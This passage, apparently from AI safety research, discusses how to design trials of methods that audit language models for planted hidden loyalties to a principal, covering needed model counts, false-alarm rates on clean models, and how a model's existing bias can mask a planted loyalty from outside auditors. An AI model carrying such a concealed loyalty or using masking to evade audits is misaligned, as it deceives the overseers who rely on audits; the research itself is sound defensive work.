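AuditBench would allow a small first trial, but its four Russia models all have the same principal. Running each model 16 times would give 64 results but little evidence of how well a method finds other principals. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two methods with success rates of 40 and 60 percent, researchers would need roughly 95 planted models, or fewer if the methods tend to succeed on the same models. The models should vary in their principal, in both dimensions of loyalty, and in how sharply the loyalty activates.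 Some should have a principal that is not on the auditor's list.

The trial also needs many clean models. If a method flags none of 20 clean models, its true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 14 percent.

Clean models also have preferences, which can look like a planted loyalty or hide one. Existing audits found that several models already judge Russia harshly. Suppose a clean model has a preference gap of −1.0 for Russia and a planted loyalty adds 1.0. The audit would then show no gap, and the loyal model would look fairer than the clean one. Researchers running the trial could discover this by comparing the two models. In a real audit, a developer might have an earlier version to compare, but an outside auditor often would not.
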